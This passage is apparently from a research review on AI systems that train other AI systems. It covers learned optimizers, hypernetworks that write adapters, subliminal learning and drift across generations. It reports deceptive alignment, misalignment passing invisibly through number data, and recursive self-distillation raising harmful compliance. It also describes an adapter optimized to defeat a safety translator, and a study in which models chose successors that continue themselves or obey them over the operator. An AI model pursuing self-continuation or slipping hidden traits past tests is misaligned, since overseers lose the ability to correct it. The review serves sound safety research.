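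On the other hand, people can meta-train a rule for good behavior under changed conditions, whereas Adam has little to adjust. In Celo2, the learned part is a small component of a mostly hand-designed optimizer, so it may have little influence on which solution the model reaches. Learned objectives give the trainer more direct influence. In DiscoRL, for example, the meta-network sets the targets for the agent's policy. The argument is a good reason to test models from learned trainers on unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show that they will behave worse than models trained with Adam.

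### Whether a trainer could have its own goals

A more speculative argument is that the trainer itself could be a mesa-optimizer and shape other models to serve its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a chain of AI services in which each one develops the next. A service in the middle would be a meta-optimizer for the one below it and could also be a mesa-optimizer in relation to the one above. If its mesa-objective differed from what the service above had selected for, it could pass that difference down the chain.

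They also give a simple model of when training would produce a system that searches. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, N the number of different situations the system must handle, x the amount of search the system does itself, and f(x) the cost of training it to search that much. The optimization available for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

The first term is what remains for preparing the system for each situation in advance. If each unit of search requires ten units of training, so that f(x) = 10x, then adding a unit of search lowers the first term by 10/N and raises the second by 1. Search is therefore worthwhile when there are more than ten situations. A learned trainer has to handle many different models and datasets, so by this reasoning meta-training should favor search, provided the trainer is large enough to do it.

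To steer another model towards a goal, a trainer would need at least some model of how its outputs affect that model's later behavior. A plan that extends over many training steps would also require memory. The trainer's output would need enough capacity to encode something beyond what the training data call for. Existing trainers differ greatly in these respects:

| Trainer | Model of consequences | Memory | Output |
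|---|---|---|---|
| Per-weight network (small_fc) | None; it receives 39 statistics for each weight | Running averages of gradients | One change per weight, always from the same 197 numbers |
| Hypernetwork built on a language model (Doc-to-LoRA) | The language model has broad knowledge, but the hypernetwork never sees how its adapter performs in use | None from one document to the next | A complete adapter |
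| Language-model agent | It can predict results and run tests to check them | Its context and any files it saves | Training data, code and settings |

A network like small_fc has no information about what the trained model is for and too few parameters to represent a plan. It therefore can't have goals of this kind, but it can still have a harmful bias.

Doc-to-LoRA's output has enough capacity to change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the document. Its training included no unrelated questions, so nothing penalized such changes, and the interference described earlier shows that they occur. But this interference looks like an ordinary error, and there is no evidence that the hypernetwork plans anything.

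Only the language-model agent meets all three conditions. Meeting them would let it pursue a goal through the models it trains, but doesn't show that it has one. Any such goal would probably come from the agent's own training, since developers don't usually meta-train these agents to train other models. A trainer can also transmit traits without having any goal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to the kind that would cause a catastrophe. Many of the cases involve very simple systems, such as agents that collect keys and ignore the chests, and any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This is a strong objection to extrapolating from toy agents, but a model that can explain the right goal doesn't necessarily pursue it. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive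 alignment" for the hypothetical case of a model that understands the base objective but pursues it only to keep training from changing its own goal.

### Optimization inside transformers

The closest observed case of an unintended learned optimizer comes from small transformers. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. Each sequence had a different hidden rule for how one item led to the next, so the transformer had to infer the rule from the items it had already seen.

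One way to do this is to fit a linear model Φ to the sequence by minimizing its squared prediction error so far:

Lₜ(Φ) = Σ ½‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², summed over i = 1, …, t − 1

Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4. At Φ = 0, the gradient is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step moves Φ to 2, so the predicted next item is 2 × 4 = 8.

An attention layer without the softmax can do the same calculation. It compares the current item, 4, with the earlier items, 1 and 2, by multiplying them, which gives 4 and 8. It then weights the items that followed them, 2 and 4, by these results and adds them up: 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 8 again. The layer has taken a step of gradient descent without changing its stored weights.

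Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained single-layer networks of this type implement the step almost exactly. In ordinary seven-layer transformers, prediction error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a related gradient-based algorithm. They also designed a layer that solves the least-squares problem directly. A two-layer network containing this layer outperformed every standard transformer they tried, as one would expect if those transformers were approximating the same solution.

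Later work limits how far this result extends. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to exact gradient descent when the data have a certain structure, but not in general. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested a real language model, LLaMa-7B. Its answers depended on the order of the examples in its prompt, whereas full-batch gradient descent gives the same result in any order. Learning from the prompt and fine-tuning by gradient descent also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the main alternative explanation is that a language model infers which task the examples represent, out of those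 it learned in training.

Even in the small transformers, the mesa-objective was harmless. It was the squared error in predicting the sequence, which is essentially the same as the base objective, and it concerned nothing outside the sequence. The experiments show that training can produce an optimization process as a by-product, but they give no example of one whose goal conflicts with the base objective.

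Planning is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a network playing this box-pushing puzzle represents sequences of future moves internally and that these plans affect what it does. The plans have limited reach, and on a large level examined in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), the network failed because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares.

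## What a trained model inherits from its trainer

Developers intend a trained model to inherit some traits from its trainer, as when they use a model that follows safety rules to produce another that does. Any other traits it inherits are unintended.

A trainer can pass traits to a model through data or through weights. It can write or score examples, which an ordinary optimizer turns into weight changes, or it can output the weights directly. People can read and filter examples before training on them, but a generated adapter is a long list of numbers, so they have to analyze it or test the model that receives it.

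### Safety rules as input

A company may have to apply different safety policies to users of different ages or in different countries. Eight policies can form 256 sets, too many to train a model for each. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trains a single hypernetwork to generate an adapter for any set. A frozen text encoder turns each written policy, such as one on privacy, into a vector. Attention layers combine only the vectors of the chosen policies, and a small network turns the result into one adapter that all layers of the target network share.

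The target model generates the training examples by answering each harmful request with the relevant policy in its prompt, with no policy, with all the policies, and with all except the relevant one. The hypernetwork learns to generate adapters that make the model give the same answers without any policies in its prompt. In a second stage, the hypernetwork learns from pairs of these answers to favor the one that fits the chosen set of policies.

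With all policies switched on, the adapter raised the share of safe answers from 80.0% to 97.6% on a model with 7 billion parameters. Putting the policies in the prompt gave 93.6%, and fine-tuning the model on such answers gave 97.0%. The model also processed fewer tokens per request with the adapter, an average of 577 compared with 2,082 when the policies were in the prompt. Switching a policy off usually made the model less safe in the category that policy covered. Violence was a partial exception, because the model had learned to refuse violent requests before it received any adapter.

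### Repairing an unsafe adapter

Training an adapter for a raw language model on medical or legal texts doesn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who downloads the adapter usually has neither its training data nor a set of safety examples. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with neural weight translation, in which a network takes the weights of an unsafe adapter as input and outputs a safer version.

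They trained the translator on pairs of adapters from eight professional fields. One adapter in each pair had learned only from texts in its field, and the other from the same texts plus safety examples. The system contains a cautious translator, which makes small corrections and preserves expertise, and an aggressive one, which makes large corrections. A third network looks at simple statistics of each adapter matrix W and chooses a mixture g between 0 and 1:

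W_new = (1 − g) · T_cautious(W) + g · T_aggressive(W)

Across seven base models, the success rate of harmful requests fell from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on questions in the adapter's field fell by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for adapters trained with safety examples. None of the base models had learned to refuse requests, so the refusals must have come from the translated weights. This is strong evidence that one network can give another a behavioral trait just by writing weights.

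The aggressive translator learned to replace every adapter with nearly the same safe one, which erased much of the expertise. Adapters from different fields that had real safety training were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.085 between them. After aggressive translation, it was 0.909.

### Turning advice into weights

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, used a hypernetwork to help an agent learn from its failures. After a failed attempt, a supervisor model reads the record and writes advice, consisting of a general skill and a diagnosis of what went wrong. The hypernetwork turns the agent's instructions and the latest advice into an adapter for the next attempt:

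θₜ = θ + h(cₜ; φ)

Here θ is the agent's fixed weights and cₜ is the text the hypernetwork reads before attempt t. Each new adapter replaces the previous one. To train the hypernetwork, Wen and colleagues recorded an agent that had the advice in its prompt and kept the attempts that succeeded. The hypernetwork then learned to generate adapters that made the agent take the same actions without seeing the advice. Wen and colleagues started from Doc-to-LoRA's published weights, which had almost no success on these tasks without this training.

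Wen and colleagues tested an agent with 4 billion parameters on household tasks in ALFWorld, with the agent's own model as its supervisor. The agent succeeded on 64.7% of tasks on the first attempt and 92.7% within ten attempts, so the gain comes from learning between attempts. When the supervisor's advice stayed in the prompt, the agent reached 78.8%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 84.0% without advice or repeated attempts, though Wen and colleagues report that their method stays ahead when both get the same number of attempts.

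The supervisor can come from a different model family because its advice is in plain language. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent succeeded 49.0% of the time with its own model as supervisor and between 50.4% and 56.0% of the time with 11 other models from four families.

### Adapters for cultures

The hypernetwork of Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, has a much smaller output. It reads a description of a task or culture and changes each weight matrix by

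ΔW = A · diag(z) · B

The matrices A and B are the same for every description. The hypernetwork outputs only z, a list of eight numbers that strengthen, weaken or reverse eight fixed directions. This method came within half a percentage point of Text-to-LoRA on ten general benchmarks, and it has 4.2 million trainable parameters compared with Text-to-LoRA's 110 million.

Abdalla and colleagues produced adapters for different cultures by training on questions and popular answers from Reddit forums about particular countries. The adapters improved scores on a test of customs in various countries, but this test measures knowledge more than values. The forums also reflect the opinions of Reddit users, who may not be typical of their countries.

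### Performance outside the training set

All four methods carried over to some unfamiliar inputs, but the tests differ greatly in difficulty:

| Method | Unfamiliar element | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance2LoRA | Switching off misinformation and privacy policies together | Reasoning about misinformation fell by 77% and about privacy by about half |
| Neural weight translation | A professional field left out of training | Attack success was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher than with the field included |
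| Neural weight translation | 14 adapters that other people had published | Harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9% |
| vSFT | New scenes in ALFWorld | 92.5% success, against 92.9% in familiar scenes |
| Zhyper | Countries left out of training | 67.8% correct, against 70.2% for familiar countries |

Pathmanathan and Huang tested new combinations of familiar policies, which are much easier for a model to follow than a new policy. Even these combinations had side effects. Switching off the privacy and sexual-content policies made the larger model reason about misinformation 35% more often, although the misinformation policy was still on.

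Neural weight translation did much worse on other people's adapters than on the researchers' own. It improved 12 of the 14 outside adapters, including one that gave risky financial advice, whose harmful answers fell from 63% to 16%. But a publisher with a copy of the translator can defeat it. In one test, Arazzi and colleagues optimized an adapter to cancel the correction, and after translation the model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without this attack.

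Most of Zhyper's gain on unfamiliar countries doesn't depend on the description. The model scored 53.9% without an adapter and 64.9% with a single adapter that Abdalla and colleagues trained on all the countries at once. Generating a separate adapter for each description added only three more points.

### Subliminal learning

The clearest example of unintended inheritance comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), which found that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to that trait.

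In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to give the teacher a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that wasn't in a strict number format and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the owl prompt. They then asked the student about its favorite animal in many ways, and compared its answers with those of the original model and of a control student trained on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been given a favorite animal.

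The student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the version published in *Nature* in April 2026.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In another test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. The student again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

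The researchers couldn't find the traits by reading the data. Language models couldn't reliably detect them either, whether they were asked to classify the data or given examples of it in their prompts, so filtering the data is a weak defense.

The effect depended on the base model. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* article, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states that the effect occurs only when the two models have the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

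### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's or at least no further away.

The reasoning is short for a squared-error loss. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ_T the teacher's weights after a small change. The student trains to match the teacher's output f on an input x. With learning rate α, its first step is

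Δ_S = α Jᵀ[f(x; θ₀ + Δ_T) − f(x; θ₀)] ≈ α JᵀJ Δ_T

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ α ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never steps in the direction opposite to the teacher's change. If that change came from a gradient step that strengthened a trait, the student's step will strengthen the trait too, unless the change left the teacher's outputs on x unaffected.

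Suppose a model has weights (a, b) and outputs a + b when asked for a number, but outputs a when asked how much it likes owls. Teacher and student start at (0, 0), and training on owls moves the teacher to (0.1, 0), so its number output becomes 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step towards that number moves the student to (0.05, 0.05). The student's owl output has risen from 0 to 0.05, although it trained only on numbers. A student that started at (0, 0.3) would output 0.3 when asked for a number. The same training would move it to (−0.1, 0.2), and its owl output would fall from 0 to −0.1.

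Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. The teacher has extra outputs that play no part in classifying digits. The student learns only to reproduce these outputs on images of random noise, but it then recognizes real digits far more often than chance. By contrast, Hinton and colleagues' student, which learned about 3s without seeing any, was trained on other digits and the teacher's scores for them.

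The theorem covers less than the experiments because, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it guarantees only the first step, near the shared starting point. A teacher that has moved further from that point gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests longer training on the digit classifier and attributes the transfer to gradient alignment that persists over many steps.

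The theorem also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but the owl teacher was only given a different prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that in such cases the prompt has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that fine-tuning builds that vector into the student.

### Whether it is an artifact of LoRA

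In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. They repeated the number experiment on open models with LoRA adapters of different ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks, and neither transferred when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5 named wolves 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. When Nief and colleagues applied the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect remained.

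*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* likewise found no effect in three models with full fine-tuning. It also found none with plain gradient descent, although the training loss was about as low as with Adam.

Later results show that neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Feng found the effect at every LoRA rank after tuning the learning rate and amount of data for each. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it in a small model by training all the weights with plain stochastic gradient descent, which needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, but Nief and colleagues are right that it depends heavily on training settings. A learned optimizer could plausibly strengthen or weaken it, though this too is untested. The dependence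 on prompts is only partly reassuring, since a safety test with the wrong system prompt could miss an inherited trait.

### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They trained thousands of students with varied settings and counted those that were more likely than any control student to name the target animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
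|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a shared starting point is sufficient for transfer under the theorem's conditions, but not necessary. This counts against *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that transfer requires shared weights because the teacher behaves much like a random network when it generates the numbers. Still, transfer between different models was usually weak. Among OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights led to no more transfer than sharing only the pretraining data.

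Part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues built new lists by drawing each number at random, with the same frequencies as in the teacher's lists. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Comparing number frequencies with those of a neutral model might therefore expose some contaminated data, but it would miss signals in the order of the numbers.

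### Transfer between traits

A student can also inherit a trait related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favorite colors, animals or cities and measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. For a teacher with trait z, the gain in trait z′ is

SL(z, z′) = average of log [ p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) ]

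over ten questions. If a student's probability of answering "green" rises from 5% to 20%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Some teachers that favored emerald raised green more than emerald itself.

In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait came first among 30 in the remaining 24.7%, compared with about 3% by chance, and the gains were concentrated in similar traits, so the transfer is not mostly random. Testers who look only for the teacher's exact trait can miss what the student has inherited. For a misaligned teacher, they would have to check for related kinds of misbehavior too.

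### Could a hypernetwork pass on hidden traits?

Doc-to-LoRA's training resembles the conditions under which subliminal learning is strongest. Teacher and student share a frozen language model, and only the teacher has the extra text in its prompt. When Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's full probabilities, as Doc-to-LoRA does, the students picked up the teacher's preferences in fewer steps than when they trained on numbers sampled from the teacher. The students picked up some of the preference even when animal names were left out of the loss.

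A hypernetwork could therefore plausibly learn to put a hidden trait into its adapters, though no published experiment seems to test this directly. The methods described above show that hypernetworks can transmit behavior, but that behavior appears openly in their training data. For instance, Compliance2LoRA's examples contain explicit reasoning about the policies.

In Doc-to-LoRA's ordinary training, the student inherits little from the teacher because both start from the same model. The risk of passing on new traits would arise if developers gave the teacher a persona or fine-tuned only the teacher. Those traits could then reach every adapter the hypernetwork generates, rather than a single student. They could be encoded in the part that adapters for different documents share, which is large in SHINE and CLIK.

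The theorem doesn't settle the question, because training changes the hypernetwork's weights φ and not the adapter directly. If G contains the derivatives of the generated weights with respect to φ, the student's change becomes

Δ_S ≈ α GGᵀJᵀJ Δ_T

and its overlap with Δ_T can be negative. In the owl example, suppose a hypernetwork can produce only weights of the form (−φ, 2φ). Matching the teacher's number output of 0.1 requires φ = 0.1, which gives (−0.1, 0.2) and lowers the liking for owls. The guarantee would return if the teacher used an adapter from a slightly altered copy of the same hypernetwork, since the two hypernetworks would then share their starting weights.

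The hypernetwork's design also affects what a trained model can inherit. Zhyper outputs only 512 numbers per description for a model with 32 layers, which leaves little room for a trait specific to one description. Its fixed matrices A and B could still hold a trait common to all descriptions.

A trait might also enter through the document. A neutral hypernetwork could read numbers generated by a teacher model that favors owls and produce an adapter that favors owls too. This seems less likely, because Doc-to-LoRA is trained to imitate a model that has the document in its prompt, and Cloud and colleagues found that models didn't reliably pick up the trait from seeing such numbers in a prompt.

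### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could train two copies of a hypernetwork from the same starting weights and on the same documents, all lists of numbers. One copy would learn from a teacher with a system prompt about loving owls, and the other from the same model without that prompt. Both teachers would answer only in numbers, and a filter would remove anything else. The researchers would then use each copy to generate adapters for new documents on neutral subjects, attach them to the language model and ask for its favorite animal. If the model named owls more often with the first copy's adapters over several repetitions, the hypernetwork would have passed on a hidden trait. Starting from Doc-to-LoRA's published weights, as Wen and colleagues did, would reduce the compute needed.

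A third copy, with an owl-loving teacher from an unrelated model family, would show whether the effect depends on a shared base model. Training on sampled numbers would be the cleanest test, since full probabilities can directly reveal the teacher's preference for the word "owl". The tests should cover related animals and several system prompts. Researchers could also attach the average of many adapters to see whether the trait lies in what the adapters have in common. They could test the route through documents by giving numbers from each teacher to the neutral copy and comparing the resulting adapters.

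The experiment also needs an ordinary student, fine-tuned on the same numbers without a hypernetwork. If that student doesn't come to prefer owls, a negative result for the hypernetwork would show only that the data carried no usable signal.

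## What happens over several generations of training

A trained model can train another model, which can then train another. Each step in this chain is a generation. An error that enters the chain can fade over later generations, persist at the same strength, or grow as each generation adds to it. Traits that developers want, such as refusing harmful requests, can also fade or persist.

### A simple model of drift

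Suppose each generation keeps 98% of some property of the previous one. After 20 generations, 0.98²⁰, or 67%, remains. Now suppose developers also compare each generation with the original model and correct half of the difference before they continue. If p is the share that remains, then

pₙ₊₁ = 0.98pₙ + ½(1 − 0.98pₙ)

and p levels off at about 98%.

| Generation | Loss since the previous generation, no correction | Remaining, no correction | Remaining, half of each gap corrected |
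|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 2% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 2% | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 2% | 67% | 98% |

Comparing each generation only with the previous one can miss this drift. A test triggered by a 5% loss would never be triggered, even though a third of the property disappears over the full run. If the same test compared each generation with the original, it would be triggered at the third generation, when 94% of the property remains.

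Each generation may also introduce errors of its own. If e is the total error, a the share of it that passes on, and d the new error at each step, then

eₙ₊₁ = a·eₙ + d

Suppose each generation adds an error of d = 1 and multiplies the error it inherits by a. After 20 generations, the total error is 8.8 if a is 0.9, 20 if a is 1, and 57 if a is 1.1. When a is 0.9, inherited errors fade and the total never exceeds 10. When a is 1.1, each generation magnifies the error it inherits, so the total grows exponentially. These totals assume that all the errors point the same way. Random errors partly cancel, and with a = 1 they would typically add up to about 4.5.

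### A hidden trait over ten generations

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes subliminal learning from model collapse, in which models lose quality by training repeatedly on model outputs. It lists as an open question whether traits persist over several rounds of distillation. A month later, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a preference for owls in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next copy, and the process continued for ten generations.

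The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The proportional loss was much larger in the first generation than in later ones, which kept about 90% of the previous generation's rate on average. If every generation had kept only 55.6%, the rate would have fallen to 0.3% by the tenth.

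Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activations had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with owl training. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but the internal shift was still there on every test question, so a test of behavior alone would have missed it. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model's activations made the original mention owls, even without the system prompt. However, the researchers had measured that shift with the prompt in place, so this doesn't prove that the weaker shift without the prompt would ever affect behavior.

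The decay rates come from only three chains. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because most of the models' responses passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few examples survived and the trait did not transfer. Vo and colleagues cite a study of seven traits by Roe and colleagues, in which the traits usually decayed or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

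### Networks that copy themselves

The closest evidence on hypernetworks comes from networks that output their own weights. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Chang and Lipson in which such networks also had to perform a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits. The copies were imperfect, and after some generations the networks could no longer do the task. In 2021, Randazzo and colleagues trained self-copying networks to correct small errors, so that a slightly altered parent still produced a child close to the unaltered version. These networks stayed stable over many generations, partly because some of their weights were copied exactly.

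Pedersen and colleagues used selection instead. Each of their hypernetworks generates a controller for a simulated task, as well as random changes for a copy of itself. The hypernetworks whose controllers score best produce the next generation, without gradient descent. In one test, 30 hypernetworks evolved controllers that balanced a pole on a moving cart. At generation 600, the researchers swapped left and right, and the population recovered nearly all its performance within a few generations. Selection removes changes that lower the score, but a trait that doesn't affect the score can still drift.

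### Learned optimizers that train optimizers

Developers could also use a learned optimizer to meta-train its successor. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, a finished learned optimizer trained new ones from random weights about as well as Adam for 10,000 updates, although its meta-training had included nothing similar. After that, the new optimizers got worse, probably because the finished optimizer had been meta-trained on runs of 10,000 steps and had not learned to handle longer ones. It also needed a hand-set rule that limited every gradient value to between −0.1 and 0.1, without which it made no progress.

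Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, trained learned optimizers without using a finished one. They started with ten randomly initialized optimizers and used them to train one another. About every three hours, they compared two of the ten on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimizer that was training it. Progress was slow at first because the optimizers were bad at training one another. After several days they matched Adam with one fixed learning rate, and training sped up. By the end of the ten-day run, they beat Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task.

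This was a real feedback loop, but it didn't lead to runaway improvement. Whether a loop runs away depends on how quickly its gains shrink. Suppose the first generation takes ten days to train and each new generation cuts the time by 30%. An endless series of generations would then take only 33 days in total. If the cuts instead shrink by half each time, to 15%, 7.5% and so on, training time levels off at about five days per generation.

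Later generations will probably improve less. A better optimizer reduces the number of updates needed to train its successor, but each update still requires running many small training tasks, and the loss on those tasks can fall only so far. People also fixed the optimizers' architecture and inputs, so the loop could not improve those parts. The ten-day run on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores used about 13,700 core-years, compared with about 5,000 core-years for the 2020 optimizer. Metz and colleagues reported its success only on the tasks used in training. VeLO, the largest later project, used what Rezk and colleagues call a standard evolution strategy instead of self-training.

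Neither experiment tested whether the models trained by later generations behaved differently. The 2020 paper cites the concern that learned optimizers could cause alignment drift, though its researchers didn't consider their own system an immediate danger.

### Progressive misalignment

An unsafe tendency can also accumulate in a model that starts out safe. The evidence comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026), which studies self-distillation. This method works like the context distillation behind Doc-to-LoRA, except that the teacher's extra text is a short cue instead of a document. In the recursive version, the teacher takes on the student's new weights after every update, so each update starts a new generation. The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused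 or answered safely. The three fixed cues were "Excellent", "I like Owls" and, as a control, "Do not help with my request".

With "Excellent" as the cue, Phi-4's compliance with a separate set of 440 harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% after only about 80 updates, and Qwen3's rose from 31% to 97% after about 120. Both models have 14 billion parameters. The owl cue raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. The control cue left compliance about the same or lowered it. In a variant where the student wrote the practice answers, compliance with "Excellent" as the cue rose less, to between 47% and 57%.

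When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added "Excellent" or the owl cue to requests before any training, the models didn't comply more often. They tentatively suggest that a cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, and that recursion amplifies the change. Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of an opening phrase by 1.1, and the phrase starts with a probability of 1%. With a fixed teacher, the student can only reach about 1.1%. But if the teacher changes with the student, the odds rise by another 10% each round, and the probability passes 50% after 49 rounds.

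The experiments suggest that compliance rises partly because the teacher keeps changing. When the researchers froze the teacher at the original model, compliance didn't rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original safe answers lowered compliance slightly. The models' probabilities changed mostly in the first few words, where earlier research found that safety training has most of its effect.

Recursive training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. The researchers then searched for harmless prompts whose updates would make the model's answers more like those of an already misaligned model, and training on these did:

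| Prompts, with "Excellent" as the cue | Phi-4 compliance | Qwen3 compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 90% | 72% |
| Specially selected harmless only | 70% | 83% |

The selected prompts show that harmless data and a harmless cue can be enough to produce harmful behavior. But because the researchers searched for these prompts, the result is a poor guide to how often this would happen by accident. The headline figures are also peak values, taken from the checkpoints that scored highest for harmful behavior after the researchers excluded any that produced too much nonsense. With enough further training, the models broke down altogether.

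Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, because scores on school mathematics and instruction following stayed about the same. Among Qwen3 models, the effect grew with size. Compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the largest model (32 billion parameters) and fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion).

### Choices about a successor

A language-model agent's decisions about the next model could also affect the rest of the chain. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026), Hao and Ho examined whether these decisions depend on what a model takes "I" to mean. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five identities: the model's weights, its current running process, its family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. The dialogues described what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but contained no wishes or values.

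In one scenario, the model was told that it had developed a more capable successor and would retire. It could make the successor a continuation of itself, an independent model that obeyed it over the operator, or an independent model that followed the operator.

| Identity taught | Continuation | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
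| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |

A successor can share a model's family, goal or preferences, but not its weights or running process. The results fit this distinction, so the training didn't simply make every model less obedient. In another scenario, models could change the mix of identities in the successor's training data. All five groups favored their own identity in 67% to 88% of answers.

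The untrained models were less neutral than the 96% suggests. In a third scenario, where no option handed control to the operator, they chose to keep their own preferences in the successor 98% of the time, so the options offered had a large effect on their answers. All these results come from multiple-choice scenarios. No model built a successor, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do with real control over a training run.

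### Values in self-improving coding agents

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, November 2026) studied agents that repeatedly improved actual programs. Each agent had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, and each session started from the code saved in the previous one. The underlying model, Claude Opus 5, never changed. The researchers gave each agent a short statement of values, such as favoring bold changes (openness) or caution (conservation), and restored the original statement before every session.

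Over six tasks, agents with openness values scored higher on average than agents with no values, and agents with conservation values scored lower. On one programming-contest problem, the average scores were 571,927 for openness, 550,220 for no values and 511,544 for conservation. All ten openness programs for this problem searched freely over the cells of a grid, while all ten conservation programs worked column by column.

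These differences grew over the sessions. After the first session, 20% of the five programs most similar to each contest program came from agents with the same values, and after the last, 33% did. Much of the increase came from program length, since openness agents wrote longer programs. Adjusting for length lowered the final figure to 20%.

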